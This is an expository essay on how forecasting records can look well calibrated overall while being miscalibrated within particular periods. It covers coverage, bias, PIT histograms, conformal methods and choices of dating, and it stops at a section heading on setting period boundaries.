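# Detecting miscalibration that is confined to particular periods of a forecasting record

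## What calibration, coverage and bias measure

Forecasters often convey uncertainty by giving a range with a probability attached, such as an 80% chance that inflation next year will be between 2% and 4%. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events actually occur. The usual check is to count how many outcomes fell inside their ranges. Suppose a forecaster has issued 40 ranges, each with a stated probability of 80%, and 32 of the outcomes fell inside. The forecaster did well on this count, because 32 is exactly 80% of 40. But 7 of the 8 misses came among the first 20 forecasts, so the ranges contained 65% of the outcomes in the first half of the record and 95% in the second. People who relied on the early ranges faced a 35% rate of misses when they had planned for 20%. People who relied on the later ones were probably working with ranges much wider than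 they needed.

A check on the whole record can miss miscalibration that is confined to particular periods. Describing this error precisely requires a few terms, most of them from weather forecasting and the testing of banks' risk models.

### Intervals, coverage and bias

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, whereas a point forecast gives a single value. For a numerical quantity such as rainfall, a full probabilistic forecast is a cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that the outcome will be x or less. For example, a forecast of next month's rainfall in a town might be a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 mm and a standard deviation of 10 mm. Under this forecast, the probability of 110 mm or less is 84%, and the probability of 95 mm or less is 31%.

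Many forecasters publish only an interval. A central interval leaves the same probability on either side, so a central 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile of the forecast to the 90th. For the rainfall forecast, that is 87.2 mm to 112.8 mm. The 80% is the nominal level, the share of outcomes that such intervals should contain. Coverage, or the hit rate, is the share they did contain. If 33 of 50 outcomes fall inside their 80% intervals, coverage is 66%. This is under-coverage, and the intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place. If 46 of 50 fall inside, coverage is 92%. This is over-coverage, and the intervals were too wide.

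Correct coverage is a fairly weak requirement, even over a whole record. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, point out that it doesn't test whether an interval is central. They count a central 80% interval as calibrated only if 10% of outcomes fall below its lower end and 10% above its upper end. A forecaster whose intervals contain 40 of 50 outcomes, with the other ten all above the upper end, has perfect coverage but fails this definition.

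Bias is the average signed error, calculated here as the outcome minus the central forecast. Errors of +12, −4, +9 and +3 mm give a bias of +5 mm, which means the forecasts were too low on average. Neither bias nor coverage determines the other. If the central forecast were 100 mm every month and actual rainfall alternated between 80 mm and 120 mm, the bias would be zero but every outcome would fall outside the interval. If rainfall were instead 105 mm every month, every outcome would fall inside the interval but the bias would be +5 mm.

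### The PIT value and its histogram

Counting hits and misses discards a lot of information, since an outcome just inside the interval counts the same as one at the centre. The probability integral transform (PIT) value retains this information by recording the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome, p = F(x). The PIT value of the rainfall forecast is 0.84 if 110 mm of rain falls and 0.31 if 95 mm falls. An outcome lies inside the central 80% interval exactly when its PIT value is between 0.1 and 0.9.

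When forecasts are calibrated, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, because outcomes should fall below the 10th percentile of their forecasts 10% of the time, below the 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on. Analysts therefore sort the PIT values into bins of equal width and look for departures from a flat histogram. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives the standard interpretations.

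- A slope means bias. If the forecasts were too low, outcomes landed in the upper part of their forecast distributions and the bars rise to the right. If the forecasts were too high, the bars fall to the right.
- A U shape often means that the forecasts were too narrow, because too many outcomes landed in the two tails.
- A hump means that they were too wide, because outcomes crowded into the middle.

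A U-shaped PIT histogram often means that the forecasts are too narrow, but in a record that spans several periods it can also result from biases in opposite directions. For example, if normal forecasts have exactly the right width but are one standard deviation too low in the first half of a record and one standard deviation too high in the second, about a fifth of the PIT values fall in the lowest tenth of the scale and another fifth in the highest tenth. An analyst who mistook this for narrowness would widen all the intervals, when the right correction is to move the early ones up and the later ones down.

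The histogram shows coverage at every nominal level at once, which is an advantage over checking a single level. With ten bins, for example, the share of outcomes in the middle eight is the coverage of the 80% intervals. Gneiting and colleagues evaluated 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington between May and November 2003. One of the methods, a conventional autoregressive model (which extrapolates from recent values), produced a humped histogram. Its 90% intervals contained 90.4% of outcomes, which is close to the nominal level, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%.

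A PIT histogram is much less reliable with few forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bins generally adequate, but they have large samples in mind. *Forecasting* (2020), a long survey of the field, warns analysts to choose the number of bins carefully when the test set is small. With 20 calibrated and independent forecasts and ten bins, for example, each bin has about a one in eight chance of being empty. An alternative for small samples is to plot the cumulative share of PIT values against the straight line that calibration implies, which requires no bins.

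### Forecasts of yes/no events

The definition of calibration is most intuitive for events that either happen or do not. In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004) define forecasts as calibrated if, among all the events to which a forecaster gave the same probability, the share that happened equals that probability. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days for which the forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain.

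Small records rarely contain enough forecasts at any one probability to check this directly. A cruder check is to add up the stated probabilities and compare the sum with the number of events that happened. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. These add up to 5, so a calibrated forecaster would expect about five events. If seven happen, the probabilities were on average too low by 0.2. (Seven is not strong evidence of anything, however. If the events are independent, the count has a standard deviation of about 1.3 around the expected five.)

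The sum of the probabilities can also match the number of events that happen when the forecasts are bad. If a forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance and ten others a 10% chance, the expected total is ten. If seven of the first group and three of the second happen, the actual total is also ten, though the forecaster was badly overconfident about both groups. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) formalizes the difference between an unconditional requirement, that the average stated probability equal the overall frequency of the event, and a conditional one, that the frequency match at each stated probability. The conditional requirement is much harder to meet.

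### Calibration is not sharpness

A calibrated forecast may still be nearly useless if it is not sharp. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, which for intervals means how short they are. It depends only on the forecasts, whereas judging calibration also requires the outcomes.

Gneiting and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An "ideal" forecaster knows μ and states the correct distribution. A "climatological" forecaster knows only the long-run pattern and issues the same forecast in every round, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Both are calibrated. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained 90.0% of the outcomes and the climatological forecaster's contained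 90.7%. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, with an average width of 3.29 compared with 4.65. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) attributes such differences purely to the information behind the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

Intervals that become shorter from one year to the next do not indicate miscalibration if their coverage stays at the nominal level; the forecaster may have learned more. Overall accuracy scores are also ambiguous when comparing periods, because they combine calibration and sharpness. The wind-speed study reports one such score, the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better. The best method scored 0.85 metres per second in June and 1.08 in October, and the two other methods also did worse in October. Either miscalibration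 in October or calibrated forecasts of winds that were harder to predict that month could explain this pattern. Coverage, bias and PIT values are better suited to distinguishing these explanations, since a calibrated forecaster widens the intervals in a harder month and keeps the same coverage.

### Calibration over the whole record and within its parts

All the checks so far can be run on a whole record or on part of it, and the results can differ. Calibration over the whole record is called unconditional or marginal. Conditional calibration means that the forecasts are calibrated within each part of the record. The parts must be defined by something other than the outcomes, because an analyst who put all the misses into one group would find miscalibration in any record. "Marginal" here has the same sense as in "marginal coverage", which is coverage averaged over all cases. Gneiting and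 colleagues use "marginal calibration" differently, to mean agreement between the average of all the forecast distributions and the distribution of the outcomes.

Jensen, Bianchi and Anfinsen (2022), in *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, relay an example in which a doctor gives each patient a range for the expected effect of a drug on blood pressure. The ranges are right for 95% of patients overall, but they could be right far less often for patients of a certain age, even 0% of the time, if those for other age groups are right more than 95% of the time. The overall rate would then be of little use to a patient of that age.

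The same concern arose in finance. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, criticized earlier work for testing only unconditional coverage even when the variability of the outcomes was plainly changing over time. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, applied this criticism to a rule for US banks that took effect that year. Each bank's model had to estimate a daily loss that the bank had only a 1% chance of exceeding, and regulators counted how often actual losses exceeded it over the last 250 trading days. The expected number is 2.5, and a model with four or fewer passed as "acceptably accurate". The count ignored dates, so four excesses in one turbulent week were as acceptable as four spread over the year. Lopez notes that a model that ignores changes in volatility can have correct coverage overall but incorrect coverage at any given time.

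A forecaster can look almost perfectly calibrated overall even when every forecast has the wrong centre or spread. Gneiting and colleagues take their example from Hamill, who imagined a master forecaster assigning each task at random to one of three students. In their version, the first student's forecasts are always half a standard deviation too high, the second's are half a standard deviation too low, and the third's have the right centre but a standard deviation 30% too large. The PIT histogram of the combined record is practically flat, and the 90% intervals contained 89.5% of outcomes in the simulation. Gneiting and colleagues do not report coverage for each student, but a calculation from these settings gives about 86% for each of the first two and 97% for the third. If the students had instead worked in turn for a year each, the combined histogram would look the same, but the record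 would consist of two years of under-coverage followed by one of over-coverage.

Wallis, in *Evaluating density forecasts*, objects that the simulation has some unrealistic features, which is a reason to doubt that real errors will offset each other so neatly. But the simulation is still a counterexample, so a flat histogram does not guarantee calibration in every part of a record.

What counts as a part depends on the question. Gneiting and Resin divide by the forecast itself, asking for instance whether half of the outcomes exceeded 100 mm on those occasions when the stated median was 100 mm. Allen and colleagues mention regions of space, the length of the interval and different periods of time. Period-specific miscalibration is a failure of conditional calibration with time as the dividing variable: in at least one identified period, the coverage, the bias or the distribution of PIT values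 differs from what calibrated forecasts would produce, by more than chance explains. For 80% intervals, conditional calibration requires that

Pr(outcome inside its interval | period k) = 0.80 for every period k,

while the unconditional version requires only that the average over all forecasts be 0.80. Calibration in every period therefore guarantees calibration over the whole record, but the reverse does not hold, because coverage of 65% and 95% in two halves of equal size also averages 80%.

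## How errors in different periods cancel in the total

The coverage of a whole record is an average of the coverage in its periods, and the same is true of bias and the PIT histogram. We can use this to work out how miscalibrated a period can be without changing the total, and which extra counts would reveal the miscalibration.

### Coverage and bias are weighted averages

Suppose a record of N forecasts divides into K periods, with n_k forecasts and h_k hits in period k. Coverage in that period is c_k = h_k / n_k. Pooled coverage C, the coverage of all periods together, is the total number of hits divided by N:

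C = (h_1 + … + h_K) / N = (n_1/N) c_1 + … + (n_K/N) c_K.

Each period therefore counts in proportion to its number of forecasts. A pooled coverage of 80% means only that the weighted gaps between each period's coverage c_k and 80% add up to zero. This is one equation in K unknowns, so it does not determine the coverage in each period.

Take a forecaster who issues 40 intervals with a nominal level of 80%. Of the first 20 outcomes, 12 fall inside their intervals, and then all of the next 20 do. The total is 32 in 40, exactly 80%, although coverage was 60% in the first half and 100% in the second. A total of 32 is compatible with nine different splits between the halves, from 12 and 20, through 16 and 16, to 20 and 12. The pooled figure is the same for all of them. (Whether a split as uneven as 12 and 20 could be luck is a separate question, which requires a test that compares the periods.)

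Coverage errors can cancel only to a limited extent, because no period's coverage can exceed 100%. At a nominal level of 80%, a period can exceed that level by at most 20 percentage points. If two periods are of equal size and the total coverage is correct, the worse period therefore cannot fall below 60%, so the example above is the most extreme case possible. At a nominal level of 95%, the worse period could not fall below 90%.

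A short period can have much worse coverage without changing the total. If it holds a fifth of the record, its 80% intervals could miss every outcome, and perfect coverage elsewhere would still bring the total to 80%. If it holds a tenth of the record and has 50% coverage, the other forecasts need only 83.3% coverage to bring the total to 80%, which few analysts would find remarkable. Coverage this uneven does occur. In *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools*, Manokhin (2026) tested a neural forecasting method called DeepNPTS on 380 forecast windows. Its 95% intervals contained 66% of outcomes on average, but 3% or fewer in the worst tenth of the windows. Because the average was also bad, a pooled check would at least have shown a problem.

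Bias obeys the same identity. If b_k is the average signed error in period k, the pooled bias is

B = (n_1/N) b_1 + … + (n_K/N) b_K.

Unlike coverage, bias has no upper limit, so an error of any size in one period can offset an equally large error in the opposite direction in another. Forecasts that are 6 units too low in the first half of a record and 6 units too high in the second have a pooled bias of zero.

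Opposing biases increase the spread of the pooled errors. The variance of the pooled errors equals the average variance within periods plus the average squared difference between each period's bias and the pooled bias, with each period weighted by its number of forecasts. If the biases in the two halves of a record are +6 and −6, and the errors have a standard deviation of 8 within each half, the pooled standard deviation is √(64 + 36) = 10. An analyst who saw only the pooled errors would mistake the biases for noise and conclude that the forecasts were unbiased and the quantity was hard to predict.

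### Flat PIT histograms from two miscalibrated periods

The pooled PIT histogram is also an average of the histograms for the periods, so checking coverage at every nominal level can still miss errors that cancel between periods. Two constructions show this exactly. Each has two periods of equal length and describes the PIT values in each period by a density between 0 and 1 on the horizontal axis. Calibrated forecasts have a density of 1 everywhere.

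In the first construction, WIDTH, the forecasts are too wide in one period and too narrow in the other. The PIT density is 6u(1 − u) in the first period, a hump in the middle of the scale, and 2 − 6u(1 − u) in the second, a U shape. The two add up to 2 at every u, so their average is 1 and the pooled histogram is flat. The area under the first density up to u is 3u² − 2u³. Coverage of the 80% intervals in the first period is the area between 0.1 and 0.9:

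(3 × 0.81 − 2 × 0.729) − (3 × 0.01 − 2 × 0.001) = 0.972 − 0.028 = 94.4%.

Coverage in the second period must then be 160% − 94.4% = 65.6%. The gaps are larger for 50% intervals, which contain 68.8% of outcomes in the first period and 31.3% in the second.

In the second construction, DIRECTION, the forecasts are too low in the first period and too high in the second. The PIT density is 2u in the first period, as if every outcome were the larger of two independent draws from its forecast distribution, and 2(1 − u) in the second, as if every outcome were the smaller of two such draws. These densities also average to 1. The area under 2u from 0 to u is u², so the 80% intervals cover 0.81 − 0.01 = 80% of outcomes in the first period and, by symmetry, 80% in the second. But in the first period 19% of outcomes fall above the interval and 1% fall below it, and in the second period these percentages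 are reversed.

| Construction | Period | Below the 80% interval | Inside | Above the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIDTH | First | 2.8% | 94.4% | 2.8% |
| WIDTH | Second | 17.2% | 65.6% | 17.2% |
| DIRECTION | First | 1% | 80% | 19% |
| DIRECTION | Second | 19% | 80% | 1% |
| Either | Both together | 10% | 80% | 10% |

An analyst could detect the miscalibration in WIDTH by computing coverage separately for each period. The same check would not reveal the miscalibration in DIRECTION at any nominal level, because a central interval that leaves a probability a at each end has coverage (1 − a)² − a² = 1 − 2a in both periods, which is exactly its nominal level.

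The remedy is to count the misses above and below the interval separately in each period. This needs no extra data, since checking whether an outcome missed its interval also shows on which side it fell. It works even when the forecaster published only intervals and not the full distributions that PIT values require. The counts are small, however. In a period of 20 forecasts, DIRECTION would produce on average 3.8 misses on one side and 0.2 on the other, compared with 2 on each side for a calibrated forecaster.

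### The pooled count is steadier than it should be

It might seem that a forecaster with 60% coverage in one half and 100% in the other would at least produce an erratic total. The opposite is true. Let p_k be the probability of a hit in period k, and p̄ the weighted average of these probabilities. If hits are independent, the variance of the total number of hits is

Σ n_k p_k(1 − p_k) = N p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ n_k (p_k − p̄)².

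The first term on the right is the variance of a binomial count, which applies when every forecast has the same hit probability. The second term is zero if the hit probability is the same in all periods and reduces the variance otherwise. For 40 forecasts with a hit probability of 80% throughout, the variance is 6.4. If the hit probability is 60% for half of the forecasts and 100% for the other half, the variance is 4.8.

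Cancellation can make a pooled test less likely to reject a miscalibrated forecaster than a calibrated one. A two-sided test of 80% coverage at the 5% level, with at most 2.5% in each tail, rejects if there are 26 or fewer hits in 40, or 38 or more. A calibrated forecaster fails this test 2.7% of the time (less than 5% because hits come in whole numbers), while the forecaster with rates of 60% and 100% fails it only 1.0% of the time. Passing the test is therefore no evidence against cancellation. In DIRECTION, where the rate is 80% in both periods, the pooled count has the same distribution as it would for calibrated forecasts.

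This result depends on the forecast errors being independent. If forecasts made at about the same time tend to miss in the same direction, the total becomes more variable again, and the two effects can offset each other.

### Flat histograms in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters encountered this problem in ensemble forecasts. To produce one, they run a weather model many times, typically 20 to 50, from slightly different starting conditions. They sort the results from lowest to highest and note where the observed value ranks among them. They then plot the ranks from many days as a rank histogram, the counterpart of the PIT histogram. If the ensembles are reliable, every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat.

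Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned that a flat histogram does not prove that an ensemble is reliable, because unreliable ensembles can also produce one. In his example of the three students, the two opposite biases would produce a U-shaped histogram on their own, but the forecasts that are too wide fill in the middle. The 2010 conference abstract *Rank Histograms and Correlations* described the point as well known.

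Hamill's faults are mixed at random from one task to the next, whereas Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, consider faults that follow one another in time. A weather forecaster updates her model and plans to check its daily forecasts after a year. If they are biased one way in the first half of the year and the other way in the second, the PIT values for the full year may look close to uniform, so she would miss both errors. Arnold and colleagues report this effect in their case study of weather forecasts, and inflation forecasts have shown similar reversals. They add that dividing the year into shorter periods in advance is awkward because the forecaster usually doesn't know when the errors will change.

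### A correct average without any knowledge

Wallis doubts that real errors offset each other so neatly, and this doubt has some force if the errors are unrelated, since exact cancellation would be a coincidence. But a forecaster who reacts to past results can cause such cancellation, deliberately or without noticing. In the example of 40 forecasts, the forecaster may have been embarrassed by 8 misses in the first 20 and made the next 20 intervals very wide. A large theoretical literature shows how far a forecaster can get with such corrections in place of knowledge.

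In one forecasting game, a forecaster states the probability of a yes/no event such as rain each day, and an opponent called Nature chooses the weather to make the forecasts look bad. If the forecaster does not randomize, Nature can always succeed, for example by sending rain whenever the stated probability is below 50% and sunshine otherwise. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster who randomizes can bring the stated probabilities and observed frequencies arbitrarily close together for any sequence of weather, even without understanding what causes rain. This holds if Nature knows the chance that the forecaster will announce each probability, but not which one will come up.

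This applies to long records. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that the best error such randomized strategies can guarantee in general is proportional to 1/√T after T forecasts. Halving the guaranteed error therefore requires a record four times as long.

Calibration may require very little skill. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of the days and the second forecaster always says 50%.

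### Adaptive conformal inference

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a similar result for intervals. Conformal methods turn point forecasts into intervals by choosing a width that would have contained the desired share of past errors. The usual guarantee assumes that the order of the data carries no information, which is rarely true of a time series. Gibbs and Candès dropped this assumption and corrected the intervals after every outcome.

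Let α be the desired rate of misses, 0.2 for an 80% interval. At step t, the method issues the interval that past errors suggest will miss with probability α_t, and then updates this setting:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and the user chooses the step size γ. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.004 and widens the next interval, while a hit raises α_t by 0.001 and narrows the next interval. Four hits cancel one miss, which is the ratio that 80% coverage requires.

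The guarantee follows in two steps. First, α_t can never stray far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the method issues an infinite interval, which cannot miss, so α_t rises again. If it goes above 1, the method issues an empty interval, which must miss, so α_t falls. Second, adding up all the updates shows that the total excess of misses equals the distance α_t has travelled, divided by γ. Since that distance is limited, the average error after T forecasts is too:

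|share of misses − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (Tγ).

This argument does not depend on how good the forecasts are or how the world behaves. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because it covers only the average over the stream of data.

The bound is also loose for short records. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, and α_1 = 0.2, it takes 16,100 forecasts to guarantee coverage within one percentage point of 80%. For 40 forecasts the bound exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The same argument gives a bound of (1 + 2γ)/(kγ) for any window of k consecutive forecasts, which is 40 points for a window of 500. Raising γ to 0.5 would reduce that 40-point bound to 0.8 points, but a single miss would then lower α_t by 0.4. Coverage could be close to 80% in every long window only because the method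 kept overcorrecting, swinging between very wide and very narrow intervals.

In practice the method did much better than its worst case. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks with 90% intervals and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. The adaptive intervals performed well on all 12. On the four stocks they present in detail, coverage stayed within the range that independent misses at a rate of 10% would produce. Intervals without the correction drifted far from 90%, notably for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. (Gibbs and Candès chose these four because the uncorrected intervals failed clearly on them, so they overstate the typical difference.)

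A footnote in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme case of coverage without knowledge. A forecaster who wants 80% coverage can issue an infinite interval 80% of the time and an empty one otherwise. Coverage will be 80% whatever happens, but the forecasts will be uninformative. If every fifth interval is empty, coverage will also be 80% in every period whose length is a multiple of five. Dividing the record by interval width would therefore expose this forecaster, but dividing it by date would not.

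Less absurd cases occur in ordinary comparisons. Manokhin, who was promoting a rival method, benchmarked six methods, including a simple one called NPTS that samples from past values and favours recent ones. NPTS's 95% intervals had average coverage of 95%, the closest to nominal of the six. It also had the worst average rank on the continuous ranked probability score, finishing fifth or sixth in 244 of the 380 windows. These results are compatible because average coverage can be correct even when the forecasts are poor.

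### Calibration on chosen subsequences

In the 1980s, the statistician Philip Dawid proposed that forecasts should be calibrated on subsequences of the record as well as on average. The rule for selecting forecasts may use any information available before each outcome, but not the outcome itself. In the town where it rains every other day, an analyst can select the odd-numbered days. It rains on all of them, so the forecaster who always says 50% fails the test.

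Calendar periods satisfy Dawid's condition because we know in advance which forecasts will fall in a given year, but "the months in which the forecaster did badly" do not. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, impose the same restriction on the groups for which they seek correct coverage. A group may depend on the circumstances, the interval or the earlier record, as long as its membership is fixed when the forecaster makes the prediction.

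Bastani and colleagues designed an algorithm that meets several such demands at once. Its coverage approaches the nominal level within each group on a list drawn up in advance, and also among the forecasts that use the same threshold (the setting that determines the interval's width). The second requirement rules out the mixture of infinite and empty intervals. The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the data, so passing these checks, even over a very long record, does not prove understanding. But the guaranteed limit on the error in a group of n forecasts shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, so short periods remain hard to get right by correction alone.

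### Control over every window of time

A second reply is to require good performance in every stretch of the record, without naming the periods in advance. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) address an objection they credit to Bastani and colleagues, that the setting α_t might swing from well below its ideal value to well above it, so that coverage is good only because positive and negative errors cancel. Their revised method runs several copies of the original with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. They prove a bound on its average loss over any window of a chosen length, though the bound weakens as the environment changes faster.

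They also grouped the forecasts by α_t to test directly for cancellation. A method that overcorrected would have too many hits when α_t was low and the intervals were wide, and too few when it was high. On stock volatility, coverage was almost exactly 90% in a large majority of the groups. This is fairly strong evidence against cancellation in that application, but it does not carry over to other data.

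The local and long-run goals conflict somewhat. Gibbs and Candès can make the long-run coverage of their method exactly right by letting it rely more and more on old data. They advise against this in most situations because the method would then adapt more slowly to change, and they accept a small error in the total instead.

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extends local control to windows of every length at once. Its measure is regret, which penalizes intervals for being too wide as well as for missing. For an 80% interval, each unit of unnecessary half-width adds 0.2 to the loss, and each unit by which the interval falls short adds 0.8. Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best single width in hindsight. Regret therefore reveals when a forecaster is alternating between infinite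 and empty intervals.

A forecaster can still have low regret over a whole record despite doing badly in one period. Bhatnagar and colleagues describe a record in which the half-width needed to contain the outcome is 1 throughout the first half and 100 throughout the second. For an 80% interval, the best single half-width is 100. A forecaster who used it throughout would have zero regret, even though the intervals in the first half were 100 times as wide as necessary. Bhatnagar and colleagues therefore bound the largest regret in any window of k consecutive forecasts. Their algorithm starts a new sub-forecaster at every step, runs each for a limited time, and combines the active ones according to their past performance.

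The regret bound is weaker than a guarantee of correct coverage in every window. Bhatnagar and colleagues prove correct coverage in every window only under further assumptions, including that the ideal width doesn't vary too much within the window. Ramalingam and colleagues show that if the forecaster can use information about each case, low regret doesn't guarantee good coverage even when the data come from a single unchanging distribution. The regret bound is also very loose, and a calculation from its published constants suggests that it rules nothing out until a window contains around two thousand forecasts.

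The experiments are more encouraging, and they show that overall coverage can hide large local errors. Bhatnagar and colleagues applied several methods to 4,227 daily time series, with 90% intervals and 120 test points in each series. They measured overall coverage and the coverage error in the worst window of 20 points. When a conventional statistical model supplied the point forecasts, a simple method that sets widths from all past errors had overall coverage of 89.6%, but its coverage in the worst window was wrong by 29 percentage points on average. The new algorithm had overall coverage of 87.5%, and its worst window was wrong by 24 points. Some of this error is chance, since a rough calculation suggests that calibrated forecasts with independent misses would typically be off by 10 to 15 points in their worst window. Still, an analyst who compared only the totals would have preferred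 the method with the larger local errors.

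## Dividing a forecasting record into periods

To find errors that cancel in the total, an analyst has to sort the forecasts into periods and count the hits and misses in each. This means putting the record into a table, choosing which date decides where a forecast belongs, setting the boundaries, and then reporting the same counts for every period. The work is simple, but the choices can change the result, so the analyst should make them before looking at the errors. (Searching for the boundary that gives the most striking contrast requires a different kind of test.)

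### The record table

The table needs one row for each forecast, so a question that the forecaster answered five times takes up five rows. This is what a row might contain for the rainfall forecast used earlier:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Rainfall in the town in June 2025 |
| Issue date | 31 May 2025 |
| Target date | 30 June 2025 |
| Resolution date | 4 July 2025 |
| Horizon | 30 days |
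| Category | Weather |
| Forecast | 10th percentile 87.2 mm, median 100 mm, 90th percentile 112.8 mm |
| Outcome | 110 mm, first published figure |
| PIT value | 0.84 |

For a yes/no question, the forecast is a probability, the outcome is 1 or 0, and the PIT column stays empty. If a forecaster published only a few quantiles, the analyst can only narrow the PIT value to a range. Here it would be between 0.5 and 0.9, which is enough to count a hit. Unresolved questions stay in the table with a blank outcome, because deleting them can create a false trend.

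The outcome column should include the source and version of each figure. Croushore (2012), in *Forecast Bias in Two Dimensions*, studied one-year-ahead forecasts of US economic growth and inflation, which are awkward to score because the government keeps revising the data. Revisions can raise or lower four-quarter growth by up to about two percentage points. The growth forecasts were too high by an average of 0.43 points when measured against the first published figures, but by only 0.14 points when measured against the figures available in July 2010.

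### Issue date or target date

Sorting forecasts by issue date tests what the forecaster believed at a given time, and sorting them by target date tests how predictable that time was. Suppose a forecaster issues three intervals every year, for one, two and three years ahead. If a shock in 2020 makes every forecast for that year miss, sorting by target date puts all three misses in 2020. Sorting by issue date spreads them over 2017, 2018 and 2019, which makes the shock much harder to see. If instead the forecaster was overconfident in 2018 and all three intervals issued that year missed, sorting by issue date would group these misses in 2018 and make the overconfidence easy to see. Sorting by target date would spread them over 2019, 2020 and 2021.

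The resolution date is a poor basis for defining periods because it can depend on the outcome. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 may resolve "yes" in 2026 but cannot resolve "no" until the deadline. The forecaster knows the issue and target dates when making the forecast, so both dates satisfy Dawid's condition for selecting subsequences. Questions that ask when something will happen have no target date, because the date is the outcome, so the analyst should sort them by issue date.

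An analyst cannot separate the effects of issue date, target date and horizon, however large the record, because the target date is always the issue date plus the horizon. For example, if coverage falls by one percentage point with each later target year, the figures are the same as if coverage fell by one point with each later issue year and by another point with each extra year of horizon.

Researchers who follow people over time have the same problem, since year of birth plus age gives the calendar year. Fannon and Nielsen (2018) explain in *Age-period cohort models* that researchers cannot separate the straight-line trends in the effects of age, calendar year and year of birth, but can identify departures from a straight line. For example, a researcher can ask whether consumption changed more between 2008 and 2009 than between 2007 and 2008. Similarly, a forecast analyst can ask whether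 coverage dropped more between target years 2019 and 2020 than between 2018 and 2019.

Fannon and Nielsen point out that this comparison assumes a sudden change affects all birth cohorts equally. The equivalent assumption for forecasts, that a sudden change affects them all equally whenever they were made, is often doubtful. The 2020 pandemic surprised people who had made forecasts for that year in 2018, but anyone forecasting in November 2020 already knew about it.

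The most practical approach is to hold the horizon fixed, for example by comparing only one-year-ahead forecasts. The issue date and target date are then always the same interval apart, so grouping by either date gives the same groups with different labels. This comparison can show that one-year-ahead forecasts became worse, but not whether the forecaster's judgment deteriorated or the world became harder to predict. That requires other evidence, such as how other forecasters did on the same questions.

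### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Two gradings of Ray Kurzweil's predictions show how little one can infer from a single issue date. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil, an inventor, described the technology of 2009, 2019 and other years. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher of AI predictions, later recruited volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 and 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false.

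*Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (Armstrong, 2013) reports 531 assessments by nine volunteers of 172 statements from Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. The volunteers judged the statements true or weakly true in 42% of assessments and false or weakly false in 46%. For 2019, 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* (2020) reports that they chose true in 12% of cases, weakly true in 12%, undecided in 10%, weakly false in 15% and false in 52%. The share of assessments that were at least weakly true fell from 42% for 2009 to 24% for 2019.

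One explanation is that predictions for 20 years ahead are harder than predictions for 10 years ahead. Another is that technology progressed more slowly relative to Kurzweil's expectations in the 2010s than in the 2000s. The two gradings cannot distinguish between these explanations, because every prediction with the later target date also has the longer horizon. Adding predictions made in 2009 for 2019 would allow a comparison at a fixed horizon of ten years, but those predictions would have a different issue date.

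The gradings also differed in ways unrelated to Kurzweil. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013) allowed a two-year grace period, so a prediction for 2009 counted as true if it came true by 2011. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020) required a prediction to be true in 2019 and told volunteers to ignore the effects of COVID-19. One reader remarked that ignoring those effects was unlucky for the predictions about remote learning.

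The choice of graders mattered too. A second group of volunteers, who could choose which of the 2009 statements to grade, judged them at least weakly true in only 30% of assessments. The 12-point gap between the two groups is two-thirds the size of the apparent 18-point decline between 2009 and 2019. The second grading was less careful because the statements were not assigned at random, but I would not read much into a decline between gradings that used different people and rules. Since the volunteers graded plain statements rather than stated probabilities, even a real decline would not have shown that Kurzweil was miscalibrated.

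### Where to put the boundaries

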